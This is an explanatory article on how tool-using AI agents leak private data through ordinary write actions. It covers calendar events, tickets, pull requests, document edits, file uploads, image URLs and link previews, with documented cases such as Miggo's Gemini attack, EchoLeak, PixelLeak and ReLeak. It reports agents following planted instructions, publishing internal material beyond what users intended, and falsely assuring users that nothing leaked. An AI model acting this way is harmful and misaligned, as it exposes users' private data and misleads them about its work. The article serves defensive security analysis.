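# Ordinary write actions as data leaks in tool-using AI agents

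## Write actions, observers and data leaks

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools (a calendar, a mailbox, a file store, a web browser) to carry out a task for a user. Agents handle a great deal of private material because their tasks require it. For example, an agent has to read a user's calendar to find a free afternoon. Agents also save drafts, book meetings, comment on documents and open web pages. Any of these actions can put private data where an outsider can read it, even though people wouldn't normally call them sending a message. Security researchers use the word "exfiltration" to mean passing private data to someone not entitled to it. Exfiltration through ordinary office actions is harder to notice than a misdirected email, and harder to forbid because those actions make up most of the agent's job.

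### Tool calls and the "read-only" label

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in its arguments. For example, the tool might be "create event", and the arguments a title, a time, a description and the name of a calendar. Software around the model runs the call with the user's permissions and returns the result to the model as more text. The model can then make another call, and one errand may take dozens of them.

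Designers usually sort tools by whether they change anything, and treat read-only tools as safe and tools that write as risky. A blog post by the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, describes four labels for this sorting. A tool's supplier can declare whether the tool modifies its environment, whether the change is destructive, whether repeating the same call is harmless, and whether the tool reaches outside entities. An application that trusts the supplier may then skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool. A tool without labels is treated as the worst case on all four.

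A tool that fetches web pages can accurately be labelled read-only, because fetching a page modifies nothing on the user's side. An application that checks only this label will therefore allow the request without asking the user. Yet OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that requesting a page sends the site the full URL, and that websites commonly log these URLs. A URL can contain private data, such as an email address or the title of a document. The user may not see the request, because software often loads embedded images or previews links in the background. A separate label, for tools that reach outside entities, does cover page fetching. The protocol's maintainers mention a rule that would use this label to block such tools in any session that has already accessed private data.

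Usually only the site's owner can read the log, but Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported an exception. Agents that OpenAI apparently built requested a single Vanderbilt University news address tens of thousands of times. The university publishes its web statistics, so one user's access key and the agents' queries about FBI crime data appeared on a public page.

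It is better to define a write action by its result than by whether the tool's designer thought of it as writing. Any tool call that leaves something another party can read is a write action, and this includes web requests.

### Observers and audiences

An observer is anyone or anything that can read some result of a write action, such as a person, an account, a server or a background process that indexes files. An output's audience is all of its observers, including those that never read it.

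Suppose a manager asks an agent to add a note to Thursday's meeting: "Go over Dana's redundancy terms." Only the manager can read the note if it goes in their own calendar, but everyone at the company, including Dana, can read it if it goes in the team calendar. The two tool calls differ only in the calendar name. The agent can't tell from the note's wording which call is safe. It needs to know the sharing settings, which are stored in the calendar system and may be on a screen the agent has never opened.

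An observer model is the agent's or the surrounding system's account of who can observe each output. It can be wrong in ordinary ways. The agent may assume that a calendar is private because most calendars are. It may count the invited guests but overlook colleagues who have access to the guests' calendars. An observer model can also become outdated if the manager later shares the calendar, because the new viewers can see the notes already in it.

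The same content can be appropriate for one reader and not another, so identifying the audience is not enough to rule out a leak. *Capable but Careless* (2026) calls the failure to account for this "recipient misalignment". It bases its tests on contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its context. The tests give every model the same description of the user's applications and evaluate only what the model chooses to transmit, so that errors in operating the interface are not counted as bad judgement. A reader set is a stricter way to record who is entitled to what. It is a label listing the people and accounts allowed to read a piece of data, and a leak occurs when the audience includes anyone not on that list.

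The way an agent carries out a task can change who sees the user's information. *SPILLage* (2026), a study of oversharing by web agents, describes an agent shopping for blood-glucose supplies. If the agent types into the search box that the buyer is recently divorced, the shop can see it. If the agent reveals the same fact by clicking through the site, trackers that log navigation may also capture it. Even if the agent never mentions the divorce, an observer can infer it from a search on behalf of a "single mom". An observer model that covers only explicit statements will miss this kind of leak.

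### Indirect prompt injection

Attackers cause some leaks deliberately, usually through indirect prompt injection. An attacker with no authority over the agent places instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to such an attack: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working on it, and an outside source that the agent consults. The user is innocent and generally the victim, whereas in direct injection the user is the attacker and types the instructions into the ordinary interface.

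Greshake and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In one of their mock scenarios, the user asks an ordinary question about Albert Einstein, and the model retrieves an encyclopedia page that contains the attacker's instructions.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the standard explanation of why a model would obey instructions in an encyclopedia page. Models are useful because they follow instructions in plain language, but they receive everything, whether from the user, an e-mail or a web page, as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), so they cannot reliably identify who an instruction came from. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text as a command when it should have treated it as data.

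The trifecta of the title is a set of three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

- the agent has access to private data;
- the agent takes in untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control;
- the agent has some way to communicate with the outside.

According to Willison, any tool that can make a web request meets the third condition, even one that only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. One tool can also meet more than one condition. Anthropic's Claude chat assistant keeps memories of past conversations, and Willison (2026) observes that its page-fetching tool can both bring in hostile instructions and send data out through the addresses it opens. Anthropic therefore restricts which addresses the tool can open.

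Nobody can therefore judge a tool's risk by examining the tool alone. The Model Context Protocol maintainers give the example of e-mail search, whose risk depends on what else the agent can do. Users routinely combine tools from several suppliers in one session, and a supplier whose tool meets only one of the three conditions cannot see whether the other two are met.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) describes an attack as needing both a source and a sink, terms borrowed from conventional security engineering. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party or following a link. This is close to Willison's account, except that private data is treated as part of the context that makes a sink dangerous. It is also somewhat broader,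 because a sink might delete files instead of leaking them. A calendar can be both source and sink. The news site Android Authority described a case in which Google's Gemini assistant read an attacker's invitation and then wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new event that the attacker could see.

OpenAI leans towards defending the sink rather than the source. It has found that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with plausible stories. Recognising such an attack amounts to recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. Filters that classify incoming text as malicious or harmless do not usually catch the more developed attacks. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer trains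 the worker to spot fraud, but also has the payment system cap refunds because it expects some fraud to succeed.

OpenAI also says that the model's training leads it to refuse in most of the cases the company knows of, though we have only the company's word for this. However, past fixes support its advice. Willison's 2025 essay lists seventeen products and features in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts since April 2023, including Slack, Amazon Q and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route by which the data got out, but the models were still easy to trick.

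### Leaks without an attacker

If theft requires untrusted content, an agent that reads only trusted material is safe from this kind of attacker, but it can still publish the user's data without an attacker's involvement.

The largest documented example is *PixelLeak*, which the security company Glow released in September 2026. Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations in public repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site. *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) explains how they got there. Developers had asked coding agents to attach before-and-after screenshots to pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting review. GitHub's command-line tool could add text to a pull request but not images. A human would have dragged the image into a browser window, but the agents could only use a terminal,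 so they created new public repositories, put the screenshots in them and linked to them from the private pull requests.

Glow reproduced the behaviour in a laboratory, and the agent's recorded reasoning was about making the images visible to the reviewers. It did this by making them visible to everyone. The images included customer billing records and an internal payments console. By Glow's count, 93% of the cases were under an employee's personal username, where a company that checks only its own GitHub account would not look. The scanners that catch passwords in code do not read screenshots. The figures come from Glow alone, but the mechanism is simple enough to be believable without them.

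The problem isn't limited to one missing feature, either. Anthropic described a similar incident in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's test results and known faults. While preparing code-related material for a staff member, an earlier version of the model posted it as a public GitHub gist (a small shareable page of text or code) against that person's intent.

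These leaks are hard to spot because the agent often completes its task anyway. In a pilot study of 39 task sequences, *PrivacyFlow* (2026) counted 87 privacy violations by an agent running on a small OpenAI model, and the agent completed its task in 67 of them. Some violations involved the wrong audience, such as too many recipients or a shared surface that was too public. In others, the agent wrote to the right person on the right topic but included details the task did not need. *PrivacyFlow* attributes part of the problem to the agent gathering information over a series of tasks and then revealing in one task what it learned for another.

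Asking the agent afterwards is a weak check for leaks. *AgentTell* (2026), a study of browser agents built on six models, examined 4,663 sessions in which private information had leaked. In 34.5% of them, the agent's closing message assured the user that it had disclosed no personal details or account information, and this happened with all six models.

The choice of defence depends on whether a leak was caused by an attack or happened unprompted. An attacker arranges in advance to see what the agent writes, whereas an unprompted leak may leave a file exposed that nobody has read but somebody could find next year. A filter for malicious instructions is useless against PixelLeak, which involved none. Closing a sink works against both kinds of leak. Teaching the agent to judge its audience better should help most with unprompted leaks, since an attacker can lie about who will be reading.

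### Lampson's covert channels

The general problem is older than language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on confidential data and wants to be certain that the service cannot pass the data to the service's owner. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three classes. Storage channels are places that the service can write to and another program can read, such as a file. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as its bill, in which it might encode a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels are "those not intended for information transfer at all". Lampson's example is the service's effect on the system load, which another program can measure and decode.

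By Lampson's definition, few of the leaks in agents are covert. A calendar event or a shared file is storage, and people share calendars so that others will read them. A web request resembles his example of the bill, because the site needs an address to serve the page and that address can carry private data. These features exist for communication, though their use to leak data is hidden. Later security writers broadened "covert channel" to include storage channels, so the modern term can cover more of these cases than Lampson's did.

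The cases in *AgentTell* come closest to the original idea. An agent that opens the help guide for one subscription plan reveals to the site which plan the user pays for, and one that picks a particular congregation's registration route reveals the user's religion. The choice of page discloses the fact even though the request contains no private words, much as the load on a machine can. But a page request is still a message to the site, so this is not quite what Lampson meant. Some agents avoid the problem. In one *AgentTell* scenario, Claude declined to import a user's health records because the import would have disclosed that the user had an account with another service, and entered the details by hand instead.

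Lampson's service also differs from an agent in that it works for the person who receives the stolen data, whereas an agent is meant to work for the user, and an unprompted leak has no intended recipient. But Lampson's observation about how hard leaks are to notice also applies to agents. A customer whose program computes the wrong answer has that answer as evidence, but will generally have no sign that a program leaked data, and neither will a user whose agent finished the job.

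Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, which forbids the confined program from calling any other program. Lampson judged this impractical, and it would make an agent useless, since agents work by calling tools. A second rule, masking, lets the customer determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. This requires finding all the channels first, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could do so in a system of even moderate complexity. With an agent, the number of channels grows each time the user connects another tool.

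## Calendar events, drafts, comments and shared files

Most of an office agent's writes go into shared workspaces such as calendars, help-desk tickets, code repositories, documents and file stores. Usually someone has already decided who can read what the agent adds there. For example, an owner or company administrator has set the calendar's sharing rules, and a repository's owner has made it public or private.

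How much an agent can tell about who can read what it writes depends on the tool. A call that creates a calendar event includes the guest list but not the colleagues who can open the calendar, whom Google Calendar lists in a separate record. A file saved to a shared folder usually inherits the folder's readers, but the call may include only the folder's name. An agent that shares a file by link knows more, because it has to choose between particular people and anyone who has the link. Access is even easier to check for repositories, because GitHub reports whether each one is public.

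An agent that can't tell who can see what it writes needs better information about its audience. That information wouldn't have prevented several of the documented leaks, because the audience was already clear.

### Calendar events

In January 2026, the security company Miggo reported that its researchers had extracted details of a user's private meetings through Google's Gemini assistant. Gemini reads the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of a user's events to answer questions about their schedule. Anyone who can send the user an invitation can therefore put text where Gemini will read it. The researchers sent an invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions had no effect until the user asked an ordinary question about their schedule, which led Gemini to load the calendar's events, including the researchers' invitation.

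Gemini then created a new event and wrote a summary of one day's meetings, including private ones, in its description. It gave the user a harmless answer about a free slot. The attack was zero-click, meaning the victim only had to use the assistant normally. It left some evidence, since the new event was visible in the victim's own calendar.

Miggo wrote that the attacker could see this event "in many enterprise calendar configurations". SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* omitted this qualification and reported that the attacker had access. The qualification matters because Miggo's account mentions no guests on the new event, so the attacker presumably read it through the sharing settings of the victim's calendar. Companies often let employees open one another's calendars but are more reluctant to let outsiders do so. If the attacker did rely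 on those settings, a stranger could have planted the instructions but would usually have needed a colleague's account to read the result.

The case also shows a weakness in how calendars protect private meetings. Marking a meeting as private hides its details from most colleagues who can otherwise open the calendar. The mark is attached to the event, so it was lost when Gemini copied the details into a new one. A list of permitted readers attached to the text itself would have been kept in the copy.

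Miggo does not report whether Gemini could look up the calendar's sharing settings. Even without them, the new event was a warning sign, because a user who asks whether a day is free hasn't asked to create one. Google already used a separate language model to screen for malicious prompts, but it did not stop the attack. According to Miggo, the screening failed because each instruction was something a user might plausibly have requested, so the text contained no suspicious string.

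Google confirmed the finding and mitigated the vulnerability. Its response included requiring user confirmation before Gemini creates an event. Neither Miggo nor SecurityWeek describes the technical change in detail. Confirmation should expose this attack, because a user who had only asked a question would see a request to create an event. It would help less if the user had asked for an event and the agent put too much information in the description. To catch that, the user would need to see the full description and know who could read it.

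### Ticket replies and database records

A help-desk ticket is designed to be shared with an outsider. In Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product, customers file requests through a portal and read the replies there. Staff can also write internal notes that the customer doesn't see. An agent can tell from the ticket who opened it, so the audience of a reply isn't hidden. The danger is that the agent has the same permissions as the employee who runs it, and these extend well beyond the one ticket.

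*PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025), written for the security company Cato Networks, demonstrates a data leak through a support ticket. An outsider filed a ticket containing instructions, and a support engineer had an agent process it through Atlassian's MCP server, which connects agents to Atlassian products. The agent retrieved internal data that the outsider had no right to see and wrote it into the ticket. The outsider never connected to the MCP server and needed only the customer portal.

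The researchers also used an ordinary web search to find many companies whose portals outsiders could target. This suggests how many companies could receive such a ticket, but not how many let an agent with broad permissions answer one.

Cato advises blocking any remote tool call that creates, adds or edits, or at least raising an alert. Blocking would stop the leak but also prevent the agent from answering tickets. In a general note to customers, Atlassian calls using such agents "a customer-elected action" and recommends giving them minimal access, requiring human approval for anything that changes data, and logging what they do. Atlassian doesn't mention Cato's demonstration or announce a patch in the note.

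An agent can also read every sharing setting correctly and still be wrong about who can see the data, because of a bug in the software it uses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* mentions that two days before Cato's report, the project-management company Asana had announced a bug in its server for agents that exposed customers' data to other organisations.

Customers can read a database record, just as they can read a ticket, if an application displays it to them. Supabase provides databases that software developers can connect to coding agents. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, relays a scenario from a team called General Analysis. A developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains hostile instructions from a customer. The agent copies private data from elsewhere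 in the database into that ticket, where the customer can read it.

The database used row-level security, which limits each user to certain records, but the agent connected under an administrative role that is exempt from it. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) states that row-level security remained fully enforced. This is true for the customer, who opened only a ticket that the rules allowed. The rules control which records a person can open, and the agent had moved the data into that ticket.

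Supabase otherwise accepts that the scenario is real. It first responded by wrapping query results in warnings that tell the model not to obey any commands inside them. Its engineers tested this on weaker models, which are easier to trick, and found that the warnings reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

Supabase also offers a read-only mode, which closes this route by preventing the agent from writing to the database, and a mode that confines the agent to a single project. The company still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode, since an agent that can read private data may reveal it somewhere else. Its firmest advice is never to connect an agent to production data, meaning the live data of real users. The people most at risk may find this hard to follow. Supabase acknowledges that many people who build software by instructing an AI have no separate test database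 and work directly on the live one.

Other agents may also read a comment or message. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a security exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into running a malicious prompt. Security specialists later shared the prompt on the company's internal Slack to discuss it, overlooking that some of Anthropic's own agents read Slack until someone pointed this out. They then added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

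### Pull requests in public repositories

Anyone can read the files, pull requests and issues (bug reports and requests that users file) in a public GitHub repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows that an agent can publish private material there even though it is easy to tell who can read it.

The researchers set up an account with one public repository and several private ones. In the public repository, they filed an issue containing instructions, as any GitHub user could. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look through the open issues, the agent read the private repositories and opened a pull request in the public one. The pull request revealed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

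Claude Desktop, the application in this test, asks users to approve each tool call by default, so a careful user could have stopped the leak. Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching individual actions.

According to Invariant Labs, GitHub cannot solve the problem by patching its server. The user had permission to read the private repositories and write in the public one, and the agent used that access. Each call was acceptable on its own, but making one after the other caused the leak. Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, and it sells a product that enforces such rules. This limit would have prevented the leak, but developers would have to carry fixes from one project to another by hand.

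GitHub (2025) introduced a partial defence that August. Its hosted server for agents now scans tool calls that involve public repositories and blocks any that contain a secret, such as an access token, unless the user overrides the block. GitHub acknowledges that the scan won't stop leaks of other private data. The scan would therefore have caught a password in the Invariant Labs demonstration but let through the salary and the moving plans, which look like ordinary text.

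The same release gave agents a tool for creating gists, which GitHub describes as a way to share "without touching a repository". The scan applies only to calls involving public repositories, so it may not have covered the new tool.

### Documents and drafts

Asking users to approve an edit helps only if the software waits for their approval. In *Notion AI*, the security company PromptArmor describes a test of Notion, a workspace for notes and documents whose assistant can edit pages. In the test, a user uploads a job applicant's résumé containing hidden instructions and asks the assistant to update a hiring tracker. The assistant followed the hidden instructions and inserted an image into the tracker without waiting for approval. The image caused the user's browser to send the tracker's contents to an attacker's server.

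Notion prompted the user to confirm that they trusted the outside site only after it had saved the edit and the browser had contacted the server, so refusing did not prevent the leak. The leaked material included salary expectations, feedback on candidates and the company's diversity hiring goals.

The tracker's sharing settings would not have revealed this leak, because the edit exposed the contents to the attacker without giving them permission to open the page. An agent that checked who could open the tracker before writing to it would have received a correct answer and still leaked the contents.

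PromptArmor found a related weakness in email drafts. Notion Mail's drafting assistant could also insert outside images, so displaying a draft could leak data before the user sent anything. The exposure was smaller because this assistant appeared to read only Notion material that the user had explicitly mentioned.

PromptArmor reported the problem on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a company that receives vulnerability reports for other organizations. HackerOne closed the report as not applicable five days later, apparently before it had reached Notion. PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January 2026, and Notion deployed a fix for the document edits that night. PromptArmor had also recommended that Notion stop mail drafts from loading outside images automatically, but it reports no separate fix for drafts.

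### File uploads to another account

Companies often restrict an agent to a list of approved internet addresses. This works poorly when many customers share an address, because the address doesn't determine whose account receives the data.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separated from the user's real one. The virtual machine blocks most internet addresses but allows Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to function. Two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated a leak through that service. The user had given Cowork a folder of confidential real-estate files and a document that contained hidden instructions. Without asking the user for approval, Cowork uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account. The estimate contained financial figures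 and partial Social Security numbers.

PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records by the same route. PromptArmor writes that the researcher Johann Rehberger had found the flaw in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

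Anthropic has confirmed that the leak passed Cowork's traffic filter because the request went to Anthropic's own address, which was on the approved list. Anthropic had thought of that list as a set of safe destinations. It now regards each entry as granting access to every function at that address, which in this case included uploading files to any Anthropic account.

The fix is a filter inside the virtual machine. It passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the credential issued to that machine for the session, so it blocks requests that use an attacker's credential. Anthropic put the filter there because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Unlike the warnings that Supabase tried, the filter blocks the upload even if the agent has been fooled into attempting it.

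### Publication without an attacker

Agents have also made internal material public without any planted instructions. In the PixelLeak case, coding agents published developers' screenshots so that reviewers could see them. Glow found the images in more than 1,000 public repositories. Some of the images exposed passwords or similar secrets, personal information and live administrative access. The affected organisations included a leading AI laboratory and a Fortune 500 travel company.

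The agents in this case created the repositories and chose to make them public, so better access to sharing settings would not have helped. An approved way to attach images from the terminal might have helped, because the agents would have had no reason to use the workaround.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a smaller example, adapted from the company's internal incident log. To share a script for debugging, an agent prepared a command to post it as a GitHub gist. Auto mode, which uses a second model to screen a coding agent's actions, is designed to block this as exfiltration because the user may consider the script confidential. Anthropic doesn't report whether the script became public, but in the incident from the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the model did publish the material.

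Even a "secret" GitHub gist is a risky place for confidential code. GitHub leaves secret gists out of its public listings, but anyone who has the address can open them.

Data can reach too many people without leaving the organization. The same log records an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. The token may never have left the company, but the engineer had not intended to put it on a shared system.

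Anthropic attributes the logged incidents to overeagerness, which it distinguishes from honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes a step the user would not have approved. An agent making an honest mistake may believe that a resource is for testing when other people share it. Correct information about the audience should prevent honest mistakes, but it does less to prevent overeagerness, and PixelLeak looks mostly like a case of overeagerness.

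Better models alone may not fix this problem. Anthropic notes in its account of how it contains Claude that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The PixelLeak workaround is a fair example of this.

### Documented cases and fixes

The attacks described above were all demonstrations by researchers, who reported no victims. Supabase stated in September 2025 that it knew of no reported leak from any customer by this route. The security companies behind these demonstrations have products to sell, so they have a reason to stress the danger. But Google, Supabase, Notion and Anthropic each confirmed the problem in its own product, so there is little doubt that the mechanisms work. How often attackers have used them is unknown.

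The unprompted publications happened in real work. They put internal material where outsiders could read it, although that doesn't prove that an outsider did.

| Action | Default audience | Documented case | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a calendar event | Guests and anyone who can see the calendar's details | Miggo: Gemini put a summary of private meetings in a new event (demonstration) | Google mitigated the flaw; its reply included user confirmation before Gemini creates an event |
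| Reply to a help-desk ticket | The customer, any other participants and support staff | Waizel and colleagues: an agent wrote internal data into an outsider's ticket (demonstration) | Atlassian advises minimal access and human approval; its note announces no patch |
| Write to a database record | Anyone to whom the application shows the record | Supabase: an agent could copy private data into a customer's ticket (demonstration by General Analysis) | Read-only mode closes this route; Supabase advises against connecting agents to live data |
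| Open a pull request in a public repository | Everyone | Invariant Labs: an agent published details from private repositories (demonstration) | Partial: GitHub blocks secrets such as access tokens, but not other private data |
| Edit a document | People with access to the page, plus any server that its contents contact | PromptArmor: Notion AI saved an edit before the user approved it (demonstration) | Notion put a fix into production on 7 January 2026 |
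| Save an email draft | The mailbox's users, plus any server that the draft contacts | PromptArmor: Notion Mail drafts could load outside images (weakness found by researchers) | PromptArmor recommended blocking automatic loading; it reports no separate fix |
| Upload a file | Whoever controls the receiving account | PromptArmor: Claude Cowork uploaded a user's file to an attacker's account (demonstration) | Anthropic accepts only the session's own credential |
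| Create a public repository | Everyone | Glow: coding agents published internal screenshots (real, no attacker) | Searching employees' personal accounts can find exposed images, but does not prevent new ones |
| Create a gist | Everyone if public; anyone with the address if secret | Anthropic: an agent prepared to post a script (from an internal incident log, no attacker) | Auto mode aims to block the action |

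## Links, images, previews and generated files

Whoever runs the server that receives a web request can usually see the requested address in the server's log. No calendar or folder setting controls who reads that log, and deleting the message that contained the address doesn't remove it from the log.

An agent can also cause a request indirectly, by writing an address into an answer, a message or a document. Other software may load the address later. Browsers do this to display images, messaging apps do it to build previews, and file stores sometimes do it when processing a new document. Defenders need to know which program makes the request, because a control works only on requests that pass through it. For instance, a rule in the user's browser has no effect on a request from a messaging company's server.

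### Pages that the agent opens

In the simplest case, the agent makes the request with its own tool for opening web pages. Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, works across the company's products, including Jira for tickets and Confluence for documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a test in which a user uploaded a file containing hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo copied the contents of tickets and documents into an address on the attacker's site and opened that address without asking for approval. A user who reopened the chat later would have seen Rovo's suggestions for the tickets but no sign of the request.

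The leak worked even with web search switched off for the whole organisation, because that setting stopped Rovo from searching but left it the tool for opening search results. An administrator could reasonably have believed that Rovo no longer contacted outside sites, so the people running the system had a wrong observer model too.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian opened a case, but Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings more than two months later. According to PromptArmor, nothing prevented Rovo from opening an address it had composed itself. An address that existed before the agent read any private data is much less dangerous, and OpenAI has built a defence on this difference.

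### Images that the browser loads

An agent can cause a web request without a web tool. Chat assistants commonly write their answers in Markdown, a notation for formatting text that can include an image by giving its address. The user's browser loads the image when it displays the answer, as it did with the image in the Notion tracker, so private data in the address can get out even if the agent only replies to its own user. PromptArmor found that Rovo's answers could also include such images, so removing the page-opening tool would not have been enough to prevent leaks.

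The best-known attack on a chat assistant's answers is EchoLeak, which the security team Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that an attacker could extract whatever Copilot had loaded by sending one email, without relying on the user to do anything in particular. Aim Labs had told Microsoft about the flaw in January, and Microsoft had already fixed it when Willison (2025) discussed the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

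EchoLeak was probably not the first zero-click AI vulnerability, although Aim Labs called it that. In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Embrace The Red, Johann Rehberger recounts that he reported a zero-click leak in ChatGPT to OpenAI in early 2023. He reported the same problem in Bing Chat to Microsoft, which fixed it that May with a content security policy, a list supplied with a web page of the places from which the browser may load content. Willison described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

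The protection a content security policy gives depends on what the permitted sites do with the requests they receive. Taler (2026) demonstrated this in *SearchLeak* for the security company Varonis. When a user clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, Copilot searched their mailbox and put an email's subject line into an image address. The browser sent the image request to Bing, which the policy permitted, and Bing's server then fetched the image from the attacker's site, passing on the subject line. Subject lines can be valuable to an attacker because services often put login codes in them.

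Copilot's second safeguard turned images into harmless text only once an answer was finished. By then, the browser had already loaded the image, because it did so while the answer was still appearing. Notion's assistant also acted too late, asking for the user's approval after the data had left. Microsoft catalogued the SearchLeak flaw on 4 June 2026, according to The Next Web, and patched it the same month, according to TechRadar.

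### Link previews in messaging apps

Many people now talk to agents through messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram. When a message contains a link, these apps often fetch the page to show a preview with its title, description and a small picture. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* (February 2026) points out that fetching a preview makes the same type of request as a click. If hidden instructions lead an agent to put private data into a link, the app sends the data to the linked site as soon as the agent replies, whereas without the preview the user would usually have to click the link first.

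The owner of a linked site can receive data from a private chat with an agent through a link preview, even though the user is the only human on the list of participants. The agent may also be unable to tell whether previews are on, since the messaging app controls them.

PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, a popular agent, was open to this leak under its default Telegram settings. When Telegram previews were turned off in OpenClaw's settings, PromptArmor's test site no longer received the data. The company has opened that site to the public so people can test their own combinations of agent and app. PromptArmor believes many other combinations leak in the same way, but the test reports can't establish how many because they come only from people who choose to run a test.

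The remedy was available well before PromptArmor's report. In August 2024, Willison (2024) passed on Rehberger's advice that software posting messages to Slack can turn off previews for those messages. Getting developers to use the option is harder. PromptArmor wants messaging companies to offer preview settings for individual chats and channels, so that people can keep previews in conversations without an agent.

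### ReLeak and the files Copilot saved

On 3 December 2026, the team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) groups them under one name because they all start with an email. The victim doesn't have to open it. When the victim later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email, follows its hidden instructions and collects private data the victim has permission to read. The data then leaves through an image, a saved file or a piece of code, depending on the attack.

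The most unusual attack uses saved files. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and save them to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file stores. In Cato's attack, Copilot put private data into a link inside such a document, and nobody had to open the document for the data to leak. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Microsoft's background processes retrieved the link, which sent the data to the attacker's server. Antipov's *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (2026) reports that in tests the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended.

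As with the Notion tracker, checking who could open the file would not have revealed the leak. The Notion leak required a person's browser to display the page, whereas here Microsoft's own servers carried out every step.

The background process is an observer of the file, and usually a harmless one. File stores routinely process new documents, for example to make them searchable. The leak happened because this process also followed a link. A complete observer model would therefore have to cover what each observer does with the contents, as well as which observers have access. An agent usually can't find out what they do, because companies rarely publish how their background software handles links in saved files.

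The delay also defeats safeguards that act during the conversation. A content security policy governs what the user's browser loads, and the browser made no request. A company that filters traffic from its employees' computers would have seen nothing leave, because the request came from Microsoft's infrastructure. Even a careful user who noticed the new document might not have suspected it, because people often ask Copilot to create documents.

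To stop such a leak, the system could inspect the links that Copilot writes before it saves the file, or the background process could ignore links in files. Inspecting the links seems more thorough, because a saved link remains in the document and other software may load it later. Microsoft patched the flaw on 11 November 2026 with a change on its servers. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, notes that customers had nothing to install, but neither Faisal nor Antipov describes what Microsoft changed.

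The ReLeak attack through images resembled SearchLeak, except that the victim didn't have to click a link first. Copilot put private data into an image address, the browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing passed the data to the attacker's server. Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August, after Microsoft had patched SearchLeak in June. The June patch apparently closed only the route that Varonis had found and didn't stop Bing from relaying data. Microsoft patched the new image flaw on 15 November.

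In the attack through code, Copilot made the request itself. Copilot can write Python programs and run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment intended to limit what the code can reach. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves this sandbox, but the researchers got code inside it to send private data directly to an outside server. Anyone relying on the documentation would have had the wrong observer model. Microsoft patched this flaw on 17 September. Companies can use the same code tool in agents they build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, though Antipov reports no confirmation that the flaw affected those agents.

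Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published. The introduction to Faisal's article attributes the assurance that no customers were affected to Microsoft, but the body attributes it to Cato, which would not necessarily know. It concluded that "too little progress has been made". Microsoft patched all three flaws, but its filter for hidden instructions had blocked none of them.

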